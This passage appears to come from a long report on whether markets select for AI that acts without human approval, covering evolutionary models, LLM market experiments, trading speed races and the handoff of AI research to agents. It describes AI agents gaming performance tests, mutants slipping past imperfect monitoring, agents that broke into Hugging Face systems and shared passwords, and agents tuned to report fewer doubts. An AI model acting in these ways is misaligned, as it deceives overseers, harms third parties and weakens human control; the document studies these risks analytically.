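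For human-directed firms, the handover from one service to the next is a convenient point for a person to approve the work. If one large system does the whole job, a person sees only the request and the result, unless the firm pays to interrupt it. Approval is therefore harder if the critics are right, and only slightly easier if Hanson is, since a chain of small services can run without anyone checking the handovers. Hanson's historical argument has held up better for firms that apply AI than for suppliers of foundation models, of which there are few. He lists several policies that make technology firms larger than they need to be, including regulations with fixed compliance costs. A rule requiring elaborate review could thus push small human-directed firms out of the market.

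### Whether AI-run entrants will grow faster

All the evidence on slow selection comes from firms that had to hire people and build premises to grow. An AI-run entrant can rent more computing power and run another copy of its software the same day. Retail chains also grow by copying, and *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025) describes US retail activity shifting between 1987 and 2017 towards chain stores with similar productivity. A software business can copy itself far more cheaply than a shop can, so an *s* of 0.5 or even 2 is conceivable.

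Business formation has risen, though not explosively. US business applications reached 5.6 million in 2025 and have grown 24% since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and growth was strongest in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to a Citadel Securities note reported in PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). By November 2026, applications had exceeded 500,000 a month for seven straight months, a rate of more than six million a year. Almost none of the founders planned to hire anyone, according to Duprey's *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (2026).

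Businesses without employees could be using AI to do the work, but they could also be run by freelancers or people with a sideline. An application doesn't establish that a business has started operating, or that it has taken customers from other firms. Many of these founders probably approve everything their AI does, which makes their businesses human-directed. The figures are therefore evidence that AI may be making it easier to start a firm, but they provide very little evidence about whether autonomous firms outcompete human-directed ones.

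It may also be too early to see an effect. In the late 1990s, faster productivity growth came three to four years after a surge of new firms, according to the World Economic Forum's *Productivity, innovation and friction in the economy* (2017). Under the replicator equation with an *s* of 0.5, autonomous operators would take about nine years to grow from 0.01% of a market to 1%, and hardly anyone would notice them in that time, but they would need only about nine more years to reach half the market.

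Established firms have licences, customers and records of reliable work that an entrant can't copy, and they can match its costs by no longer having humans approve their AI's work. A fast-growing entrant might therefore end human approval in its market while winning only a small share of sales.

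## What models and experiments show when AI systems are selected by markets

Markets select AI systems as well as the firms that use them. A company can replace one AI model with another while keeping its owners, staff and customers, and developers build their next models on the ones that sold. This selection could give AI systems traits that no firm chose, which would be a problem even for a company whose staff approve every payment its software proposes.

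### Natural selection or breeding

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Natural selection requires that individuals differ (variation), that descendants resemble their parents (retention), and that some variants leave more descendants because of their traits (differential fitness). The philosopher Maarten Boudry explains in a forum post, *The Selfish Machine*, that on Hendrycks's account AI models meet all three conditions, because GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini differ from one another, GPT-3 descends from GPT-2, and the market eliminates models that do badly.

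Hendrycks then predicts that companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will adopt AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. In the chapter *Evolutionary Pressures* of his AI Safety Book, he expects AI systems to be "selfish" by default, meaning optimised for their own reproduction rather than for human wellbeing. As in biology, a selfish trait is one that helps its carriers multiply, whether or not they want to.

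Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems evolve but reject the prediction. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people with foresight decide which animals breed. Dogs became tame because breeders removed the aggressive ones, and AI companies likewise retrain models that misbehave. Even a ruthless market could therefore favour docile and obedient AI. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

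Domestication is a good answer to the fear of selfish AI, but it does little to address selection for autonomy. A sheepdog can work out of the shepherd's sight because breeders made it reliable. A firm can likewise want an AI that is both obedient and unattended, and the more docile the AI seems, the easier it is to justify dropping approvals. In the cost comparison, docility lowers *e*, the extra expected loss when nobody reviews the work.

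The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the farm analogy is too comforting. Their 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. Even breeding could go wrong, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Farmers selected animals for traits that don't affect human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control. Imperfect control also selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

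Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI in business, since nobody gives chess programs control of money. He has a better reply to the objection that anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, which leaves no central breeder in charge. Medieval dogs and crops also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and Boudry thinks that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. However, competing firms share a preference for lower costs.

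The two sides also interpret current research differently. Müller and colleagues say that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents and tests the new versions, moves AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that coding tests chosen by people largely determine which versions produce successors. His argument depends on people continuing to direct selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers a form of evolution in which earlier AIs design and propagate their successors, which could greatly reduce the role of human breeders.

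In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* added that people can judge a very complex AI only by its behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. That precedent is less reassuring when one failure can be ruinous, since confirming an error rate below one in a million takes about three million cases, as calculated earlier. Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild, and disagree mainly about how close such agents are to existing.

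### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a competitive market in which AI systems copy themselves. Each firm runs one machine, consisting of hardware and AI software. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, so people can always unplug it. The software, which people cannot rewrite, determines how the machine's output is divided. The first *h* units become new machines carrying the same software, and anything left over becomes goods for people to consume.

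Production uses up the machine, so an efficient one makes exactly one replacement (*h* = 1). If it produces three units in total, people get two. An error in copying the software could create a mutant that makes 1.01 copies of itself (*h* = 1.01) and leaves people 1.99 units. Whether the mutant spreads depends on what buyers know about it.

With perfect transparency, buyers can see *h* and each type of machine has its own price, so the efficient outcome can be stable. For example, buyers might pay 1 for any machine with *h* up to 1 and nothing for the others. A firm that ran the mutant would get worthless copies and have 0.01 units less to sell. Competition has already pushed efficient firms' profits down to zero, so this firm would make a loss, and it leaves the mutant unplugged. But transparency helps only if prices reflect *h*. If every type sells for 1, firms run the mutants at full power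 and they spread, even though buyers can see *h*.

If buyers can't see *h* at all, the mutant sells for the same price and gets the same electricity as any other machine. It makes 1.01 copies per generation while the others make one, so its share grows. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines, and people consume nothing. So many machines then share the electricity that each produces a single unit of output, just enough to replace itself. An efficient machine introduced at this point could also make only one copy, so it would never regain the market.

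Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the case in between. Buyers see a signal equal to the number of copies a machine made plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. An efficient machine can never give a signal above 1 + *a*, so a higher signal exposes a mutant. Assume the harshest possible response, in which firms destroy all the copies made by an exposed mutant. The average number of copies that survive is then at least

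*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the random error is at most *x*. For *h* = 1 this equals 1. Raising *h* a little above 1 increases the first factor in proportion, but barely reduces the second, because only an error very close to its maximum exposes such a small mutant. The slope of the whole expression is *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *hg*(1 + *a* − *h*), where *g* is the probability density of the error. At *h* = 1 the slope is 1, since *g* falls to zero at the maximum error. Some small mutant therefore always leaves more than one surviving copy. However small *a* is, the only stable equilibrium is again the one that leaves people nothing.

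The paper gives no numerical example, but suppose *a* is 0.1 and the density of the error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at either end.

| Copies the mutant makes (*h*) | Chance of exposure | Average surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

Monitoring stops the greedy mutants but misses the modest ones, and it also determines how fast the modest ones spread. In this example, the most successful mutant gains about 0.5% per generation, so it would need roughly 2,800 generations to go from one machine in a million to half of them if prices stayed the same. With monitoring ten times as precise (*a* = 0.01), the best mutant gains only 0.005% and needs about 280,000 generations. At one generation a day, the spread would take about eight years in the first case and more than 750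 in the second. The theorem identifies the stable outcome but not how long the economy takes to reach it, which could matter more for policy.

The result also depends on large errors being rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, firms would expose a mutant with *h* = 1.01 in 5% of cases. It would then have 0.96 surviving copies on average, and the same harsh response would keep out mutants of every size. Large measurement errors are usually less common than small ones in practice, so I would not put much weight on this exception.

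A more doubtful assumption is that each machine passes its own software on to the machines it builds. Companies today normally install software from a supplier's master copy, so a copying error on one machine disappears when that machine is replaced. To persist, errors would have to enter through the supplier, for instance when one AI helps to train the next, which Ely and Szentes give as a present-day example of the process they have in mind. In Boudry's terms, their machines are feral, even though people buy and sell them and control the electricity.

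### Prices and an AI with fixed goals

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a less gloomy result by ruling out inheritance, so the AI's goals never change. In the model, a firm's owner gives an AI agent some computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering the intended software. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

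The agent diverts capacity until the last unit adds as much to its score as the same unit would have added to expected profit:

*m* × (extra profit from one more unit of useful work) = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*)

Here *b* is the capacity diverted, *ψ* and *b*₀ are constants, and *m* is the fraction of profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The right-hand side falls as *b* rises, because each extra unit diverted adds less to the score.

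Falling wages limit how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work. When agents across the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with and want fewer workers. Wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable and gives agents more reason to do it. This happens without anyone inspecting the agents, but they must care about profit, since an agent that valued only its score would divert all its capacity. Labour and useful AI must also complement each other, so that less of one reduces demand for the other.

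The restraint weakens if diversion puts the whole economy at risk. Pinter assumes that more total diversion raises the probability *q* of a common loss, which leaves only a fraction *ρ* of output. The expected share of output that remains is then *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*. If *ρ* is 0.4, raising *q* from 10% to 50% lowers *m* from 0.94 to 0.7. Useful work then brings the agent about a quarter less at the same wages, while its score on the unauthorised task is unaffected. The agent therefore diverts more, which raises the risk again, so the same economy can settle at either low or high diversion.

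In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification that reduces their agents' incentive to divert. If all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, so firms want more labour and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable again, which undoes part of the improvement. More verification with the same AI capacity therefore doesn't necessarily make people better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make them better off, because it reduces diversion and the common risk without sacrificing useful production. A single firm has too little reason to make this shift, because most of the reduction in common risk benefits other firms and its own share of the prevented loss (λ in the cost comparison) is small.

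Limiting AI capacity doesn't always help. In Pinter's one-sector economy, the market can invest too much in AI capacity, in which case a small coordinated cut raises welfare. But in an example with software and consumer devices, adding AI capacity to device-making makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The agents in software firms then return to useful work, and total diversion falls. A charge on AI capacity can therefore help in one sector and do harm in the other.

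Pinter also asked leading language models for plausible parameter values for the one-sector model. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and the evidence is weak because the answers are guesses about the behaviour of systems much like the language models themselves.

### Selection experiments with language models

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested selection experimentally. In each of 25 rounds, they gave all 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem, and they ran each version of the experiment ten times. A typical problem was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task.

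Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another didn't penalise errors but charged one unit per token, the short piece of text that language models produce one at a time. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, using a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rules, so they could not plan around them.

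| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The amounts at stake explain the speed of the change. Where errors cost 500 units, an agent with average starting accuracy lost about 215 units a round and went bankrupt in about five rounds, while one that was right more than 80% of the time made a profit. Prompts that told the agent to work step by step and double-check therefore survived. The market that charged for tokens selected for prompts such as "Silence is mandatory", which ruined the answers because this model gets sums right by writing out its working. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

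The experiment's best feature is the condition with random replacement, where accuracy also rose, from 38% to 67%, although nothing rewarded it. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more elaborate, and that selection may account for only part of the improvement in the market with fines. It also makes the collapse under token charges more striking, because selection probably overcame a drift in the opposite direction.

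Pilgrim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen in a market that charges for both errors and tokens, though they did not test one. The accurate agents ended up using 283 more tokens per answer than the terse ones and making 84 fewer errors per 100 answers. If each token cost one unit, accuracy would therefore be cheaper only if each error cost the agent more than about 337 units. If a wrong answer did 1,000 units of harm, agents that bore less than about a third of it would do better by being terse. The share of harm the agent bears is the λ of the cost comparison, with computation in place of a reviewer's wages.

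Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, studied whether AI systems could keep one another generous to people. The study simulated 100 farms run by language-model agents, half growing barley and half hops. Each farm needed a partner with the other crop to make beer. Before trading, both partners saw each other's constitution, a short list of principles that guided the agent's choices. Each farm then decided how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. In each of 100 rounds, new farms replaced 40 old ones. Farms that had invested more were more likely to gain these new farms, which inherited their constitutions. A language model also revised every constitution after each round.

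All four starting constitutions told farms to share beer with people. The simple altruist traded with anyone. The enforcer refused partners that weren't committed to sharing. The norm enforcer also refused partners that didn't have this trading rule themselves. The pragmatic norm enforcer relaxed its trading rules when average sharing fell below 40%, and gave less to people when its partner wasn't committed to sharing.

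| Starting constitution | Beer produced | Beer sent to people | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 13.9% |
| Enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 21.6% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 26.7% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33.0% |

Sharing collapsed quickly among the simple altruists because farms that kept more beer expanded faster. Enforcement slowed the decline, but the stricter rules wasted about a quarter of possible trades. Norm enforcers therefore sent people hardly more beer than ordinary enforcers did, even though they shared a larger fraction of it. The pragmatic version did best throughout, though its lead in total beer for people was only borderline significant and its sharing also declined over time. Under the other three constitutions, the share sent to people had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds.

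Chassang's mathematical model shows why strict enforcement fails. If norm enforcers give half their beer to people and trade only with each other, they outgrow selfish farms as long as fewer than a third of all farms are selfish. Above a third, selfish farms have enough trading partners among themselves to grow faster. In a finite population, repeated mutations eventually push the selfish share past that point, and returning is much harder. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, norm enforcers average about 0.2% of the population in the long run, even with ten farms. Pragmatic enforcers survive better because they stop making sacrifices while they are in the minority.

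Farms in the simulation could read each other's constitutions, but a real company would struggle to check that a partner's AI follows its published principles. The main experiments also lacked a control in which farms expanded at random, so they cannot separate the effect of selection from that of the revisions. For those revisions, the model was told to add useful observations, especially about seeds, to a list limited to ten principles, which could have crowded out sharing even without competition.

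### Inheritance and human approval

Much of the disagreement between these models is about whether a harmful change in an AI's goals can be inherited. Ely and Szentes let a mutant build its own successors, and Chassang's farms pass on altered constitutions. Pinter's agents never change their goals, and Boudry expects human breeders to remove bad variants. A company that regularly reinstalls its AI from a tested master copy is closer to Pinter's case, while one whose agents rewrite their own instructions and leave notes for each other is closer to Chassang's.

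AI agents can pass on changes in behaviour through written notes, even when the underlying model stays the same. Chassang cites reports on a 2026 attack in which AI agents, during evaluation exercises, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared discoveries, passwords and attack methods on an improvised message board. One agent posted a mistaken interpretation of how its task would be scored, and later agents adopted it. The reports don't suggest that the agents fully copied themselves, but they show that something like inheritance can happen through text alone.

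None of these studies compares AI that waits for human approval with AI that doesn't. Chassang leaves people out of the decisions, and nobody reviews the answers in the arithmetic markets. Ely and Szentes leave people in charge of only the electricity. Pinter's verification comes closest to human review, but it changes the agent's incentives without giving a person the power to refuse an action. These results support the claim that markets can erode traits nobody pays for, and human approval might be one of those traits. They don't measure how much advantage a firm gains by dropping human approval.

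Approval also differs from the hidden traits in these models, because a firm knows whether its AI needs permission to act. The danger of small, invisible mutations doesn't apply directly to that permission, although customers may not know what permissions a supplier's AI has. Researchers could adapt Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment to test approval by having half the agents submit each answer to a paid human checker and wait for the result, while the other half answer at once. Researchers could then vary the fine for errors and the cost of delay to see when the checked agents go bankrupt.

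The finding about linked traits also suggests a risk for human-directed firms. A company might reasonably prefer agents that refer fewer cases to its staff, since each referral costs money. If it keeps and copies the prompts that lead to the fewest referrals, it could end up with agents that report fewer doubts, whether or not they make fewer mistakes. Its staff could still approve or refuse cases, but they would see fewer of the ones that need their judgment.

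## Markets where waiting for human approval loses the business

In the cost comparison, *d* is what a firm loses while its AI waits for a person. In most of the examples so far, *d* is a few dollars. In some markets it is the whole value of the deal, because a rival takes the deal before anyone can approve it. A firm in such a market can either let its AI act without approval for each deal or leave the market. Making the firm pay for more of the harm it causes may lead it to leave, but won't lead it to resume human approval.

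Waiting for human approval loses the business when several firms can see the same opportunity and the first to act takes most of it. A government contract with a Friday deadline is different, because a bid that arrives on Monday has no advantage over one that arrives on Thursday.

### Races on stock exchanges

The best-measured case is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities within fractions of a second. A stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers and processes incoming orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a trading firm offers 1,000 shares at £10.00, and news then makes them worth £10.02. The first buyer gets all 1,000 shares and gains £20, leaving none for a buyer who arrives a millionth of a second later, even if both saw the news at the same instant. Traders call buying at the outdated price latency arbitrage, or "sniping".

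The firm that made the offer also races to cancel it. Among *N* equally fast firms, its cancellation arrives first in only one of every *N* races, so with ten firms it loses nine times out of ten. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, show that firms making offers therefore charge all their customers slightly more to cover these losses. Firms also spend heavily on faster equipment, which does nothing for investors, because some firm would win each race even if all of them were slower.

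Budish, Cramton and Shim measured one such race. Futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago, while a fund that tracks the same index trades near New York. When one price moves before the other, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on each hardly changed. They estimated the total profit from this one pair at about $75 million a year. Spending on speed had changed which traders earned that profit but had not reduced it.

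Measuring races across a whole exchange is harder, because ordinary market data leave out the losers' failed orders. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained using its legal powers. The messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, and cover the shares of 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. The study counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at practically the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

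| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races in each of the 100 largest companies' shares | 537 a day, or about one a minute |
| Commonest gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Cost to investors | About £5 per £100,000 traded |
| Estimated total for the world's stock markets | $5 billion a year (range $2.3 to $8.4 billion) |

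A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 25,000 times too slow to compete in races between traders on an exchange. Messages in these races arrive so close together that, about 4% of the time, small random delays inside the exchange cause it to process the later message first.

The global total is the least reliable of these figures because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. Aquilina and colleagues think the cost is too small for ordinary savers to worry about. It is more serious for large investors, because market rules that ended these races would lower their trading costs by an estimated 17%.

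The same study attributes clear reductions in trading costs to the earlier move from human traders to computers. Human traders therefore lost this business partly because the machines were better at it. The later contest to make those machines a few microseconds faster earns money for a handful of firms and slightly raises trading costs for everyone else.

### Limits in place of approvals

People at trading firms no longer approve each order, but they still decide how much the software may risk and when it must stop. Drexler similarly wrote that people can approve a very fast response in advance. This works only if the software can be stopped as fast as it trades, as two failures show.

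On 6 May 2010, an investment firm began an automated sale of 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the software aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of the same size, which the firm had made partly by hand, took more than five hours. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the software sold faster.

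In the flash crash of 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Stock index futures stopped falling after an automatic control at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to return, though nobody could have worked out what was wrong that quickly. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash was caused by a single large sale of futures.

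The SEC adopted its market access rule six months later. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them. People therefore set the limits and are responsible for them, while software applies them to each order.

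The rule had been in force for a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician updated seven of eight servers and missed the last. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded. When 212 customer orders triggered the program on 1 August 2012, it made four million trades in 45 minutes and lost Knight more than $460 million.

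Knight's staff had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees then watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that gave no alarm, didn't show the limits and couldn't stop an order. While looking for the cause on the live system, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program on those servers too.

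The account that collected many of the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to its trading system. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, so an automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

Knight paid for most of this itself, so λ, its share of the loss, was close to 1. The loss brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight had a strong financial reason to install a proper stop, and it had received a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million. It fixed only that fault, so neither the rule nor having to bear its own losses made it careful.

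European Union rules that took effect in 2018 are more specific. A firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. It must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself, and when a strategy reaches that limit, the system shuts down until a designated employee turns it back on. This last rule still requires human approval, but for restarting the system rather than for each trade, and a delay at that stage costs the firm much less money.

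### Taking away the reward for speed

An exchange can also change its rules so that being first is worth less. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fills all matching orders at a single price. If several traders want the same outdated offer, the highest bidder gets it, and the bidding uses up the profit. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than everyone else benefits only if the news breaks in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand.

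Budish, Cramton and Shim wrote in a letter to the CFTC that batching orders into auctions would probably make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available at each price. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites work by Wah and Wellman showing that batching improves efficiency beyond the gains from ending latency arbitrage. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) reports that Jusselin and colleagues used data from the European exchange Euronext to calculate how long the auctions should last, and concluded that auctions often outperform continuous trading.

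A speed bump is a deliberate delay to incoming orders, and its effect depends on whom it delays. If everyone waits equally long, whoever was first is still first. If only traders accepting offers are delayed, the firms that made the offers have time to cancel them. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) compared the two designs in a laboratory market where participants could buy faster connections, using delays of one, three or five seconds, or of random length. Delays that exempted the computer making the offers reduced spending on speed by about a fifth, while equal delays made no difference. An exchange can also hold back nearby traders until the most distant one catches up. This is fair, but *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) argues that the whole market then runs at the pace of its slowest participant.

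Exchanges have tried related ideas, but no major exchange has adopted frequent batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Budish, Lee and Shim offer an explanation in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024). Competition keeps trading fees low, so exchanges make much of their money by selling speed, for example through fast data feeds and space for a trader's computers next to the exchange's own. An exchange that used batch auctions to end the speed races would lose that income.

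Auctions every tenth of a second would still be too fast for human approval, because that interval is shorter than a person's reaction time. For someone to approve each order, auctions would have to be minutes apart, and investors would have to accept that prices might move while they waited. Many exchanges already open and close the day with an auction that collects orders for several minutes, so the method is practical, but using it all day would be a much larger change than the one Budish, Cramton and Shim propose.

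### Advertising, payments, security and retail prices

Other markets give people more time, and the amount varies enormously.

| Market | Time to respond | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Online advertising | About a tenth of a second | Budgets, maximum bids, websites to avoid |
| Card payments | A second or two at the till, hours if the goods have yet to ship | Blocking rules and doubtful orders |
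| Cyber defence | Under a minute to several hours | What software may disconnect, and when to reconnect it |
| Online retail prices | An hour to a week | The pricing formula, with a floor and a ceiling |

When a web page loads, an advertising exchange invites advertisers' software to bid for the space and ignores bids that arrive late. Even if the page could wait, advertisers would not have a person approve each bid, because approval would cost more than the ad. At $5 per thousand views, each view costs half a cent, while three seconds of an employee's time at $40 an hour costs more than three cents. A rule that slowed these auctions down would therefore not make them less automated.

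How long a business has to screen a payment for fraud depends on what the customer is buying. Someone at a till expects an answer almost immediately, so software has to approve or decline the card. An online shop selling a television can take the payment and have an employee check the order before shipping it. A shop selling a download has no such gap between payment and delivery. The law can also create time for review. Since October 2024, banks in Britain with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 extra hours. Every bank has the same power, so the delay is less likely to send customers to a faster rival.

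In cyber defence, a firm has to act faster than an intruder rather than its competitors. A criminal who breaks into one computer usually tries to move on to others. The security company CrowdStrike reported that this took 48 minutes on average in 2024, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. An alert employee could interrupt the average attack but not the fastest. Firms can let software disconnect a suspicious laptop immediately, since this does little harm and a person can reverse it, but disconnecting a hospital's patient records might do more damage than the intruder would.

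Defenders can also move too fast. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which it withdrew after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Sending the update to 1% of customers first and waiting an hour would have left the other 99% without the new protection for that hour, but it would probably have prevented nearly all the crashes.

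In retail, pricing is slow enough for a person to take part, and a slower firm can survive. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large US online retailers. Two could change prices within hours, one changed them daily and two only weekly. The faster retailers tended to charge less for the same products.

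In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow retailer gains little from cutting its price because its fast rival will respond, so it keeps its price high and the rival charges slightly less. For example, suppose two shops have no costs, and each shop's unit sales equal 10 minus twice its own price plus the other's price. If both set prices at the same time, each charges $3.33 and earns $22.22. If the slow shop sets its price first and the fast one responds, the slow shop charges $3.57 and earns $22.32, while the fast one charges $3.39 and earns $23.02. The slow shop earns 3% less than its rival but slightly more than when both set prices at once, and both shops' gains come from customers paying higher prices. Brown and MacKay estimated that pricing algorithms that respond to rivals in this way raised average prices by about 5%.

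This works because customers see the shops as different, so a shop with a higher price still makes sales. If every customer bought from the cheapest seller, the slow shop would lose them all until its next price change. Automatic pricing also needs limits, as two booksellers on Amazon found in 2011. Each seller's software set its price for a textbook about flies as a multiple of the other's, and the more expensive copy reached more than $23 million before anyone stepped in. If someone had approved a $1,000 price ceiling months earlier, it would have prevented this without slowing either program.

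### Long projects

A few hours of human review can matter even in office work, most of which involves no race measured in seconds. Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to show how a person limits the speed of a whole process, explains why. A 40-hour job might consist of 36 hours of work and four hours of review. If AI does the work 50 times as fast but a person still does the review, the work takes 43 minutes and the whole job takes 4.7 hours, about an 8.5-fold speed-up. Review then takes up 85% of the time. If AI also does the review 50 times as fast, the whole job takes 48 minutes, a 50-fold speed-up.

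The extra four hours make little difference to a client who needs a report by Friday, who won't pay more to get it on Wednesday morning instead of Wednesday afternoon. But if each job builds on the result of the last, the delays add up. With review, a team can finish about eight such jobs in a 40-hour week, while a fully automated process can finish 210 because it is faster and also runs at night and at weekends.

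A human-directed firm can reduce this difference by adding reviewers. Four people who each review a quarter of the job for an hour cost the same in wages as one person reviewing for four hours, but the job takes 1.7 hours instead of 4.7. Splitting the review works better for a contract with separate clauses than for a long argument that one person has to follow from start to finish.

Companies that develop AI are close to the extreme case, because their models help to build the next ones. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, and describe employees building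 tools to keep track of the agents instead of reading all their output.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., November 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how far this has gone. It defines handoff as the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to AI agents, and divides it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

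By November, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company adopted. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while people supervise and approve the result.

Review is also moving quickly from people to AI. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decision-making has changed least, as people still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. The companies expect to finish the handoff to AI in 2027 or 2028.

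Like Gwern, Pistillo and colleagues argue that the remaining human steps hold a company back more as everything else speeds up, but their evidence of how much time people take up is less clear. They cite Wilmers and colleagues for the figure that around 80% of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for human input, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that waiting for people causes 80% of the delays in sessions.

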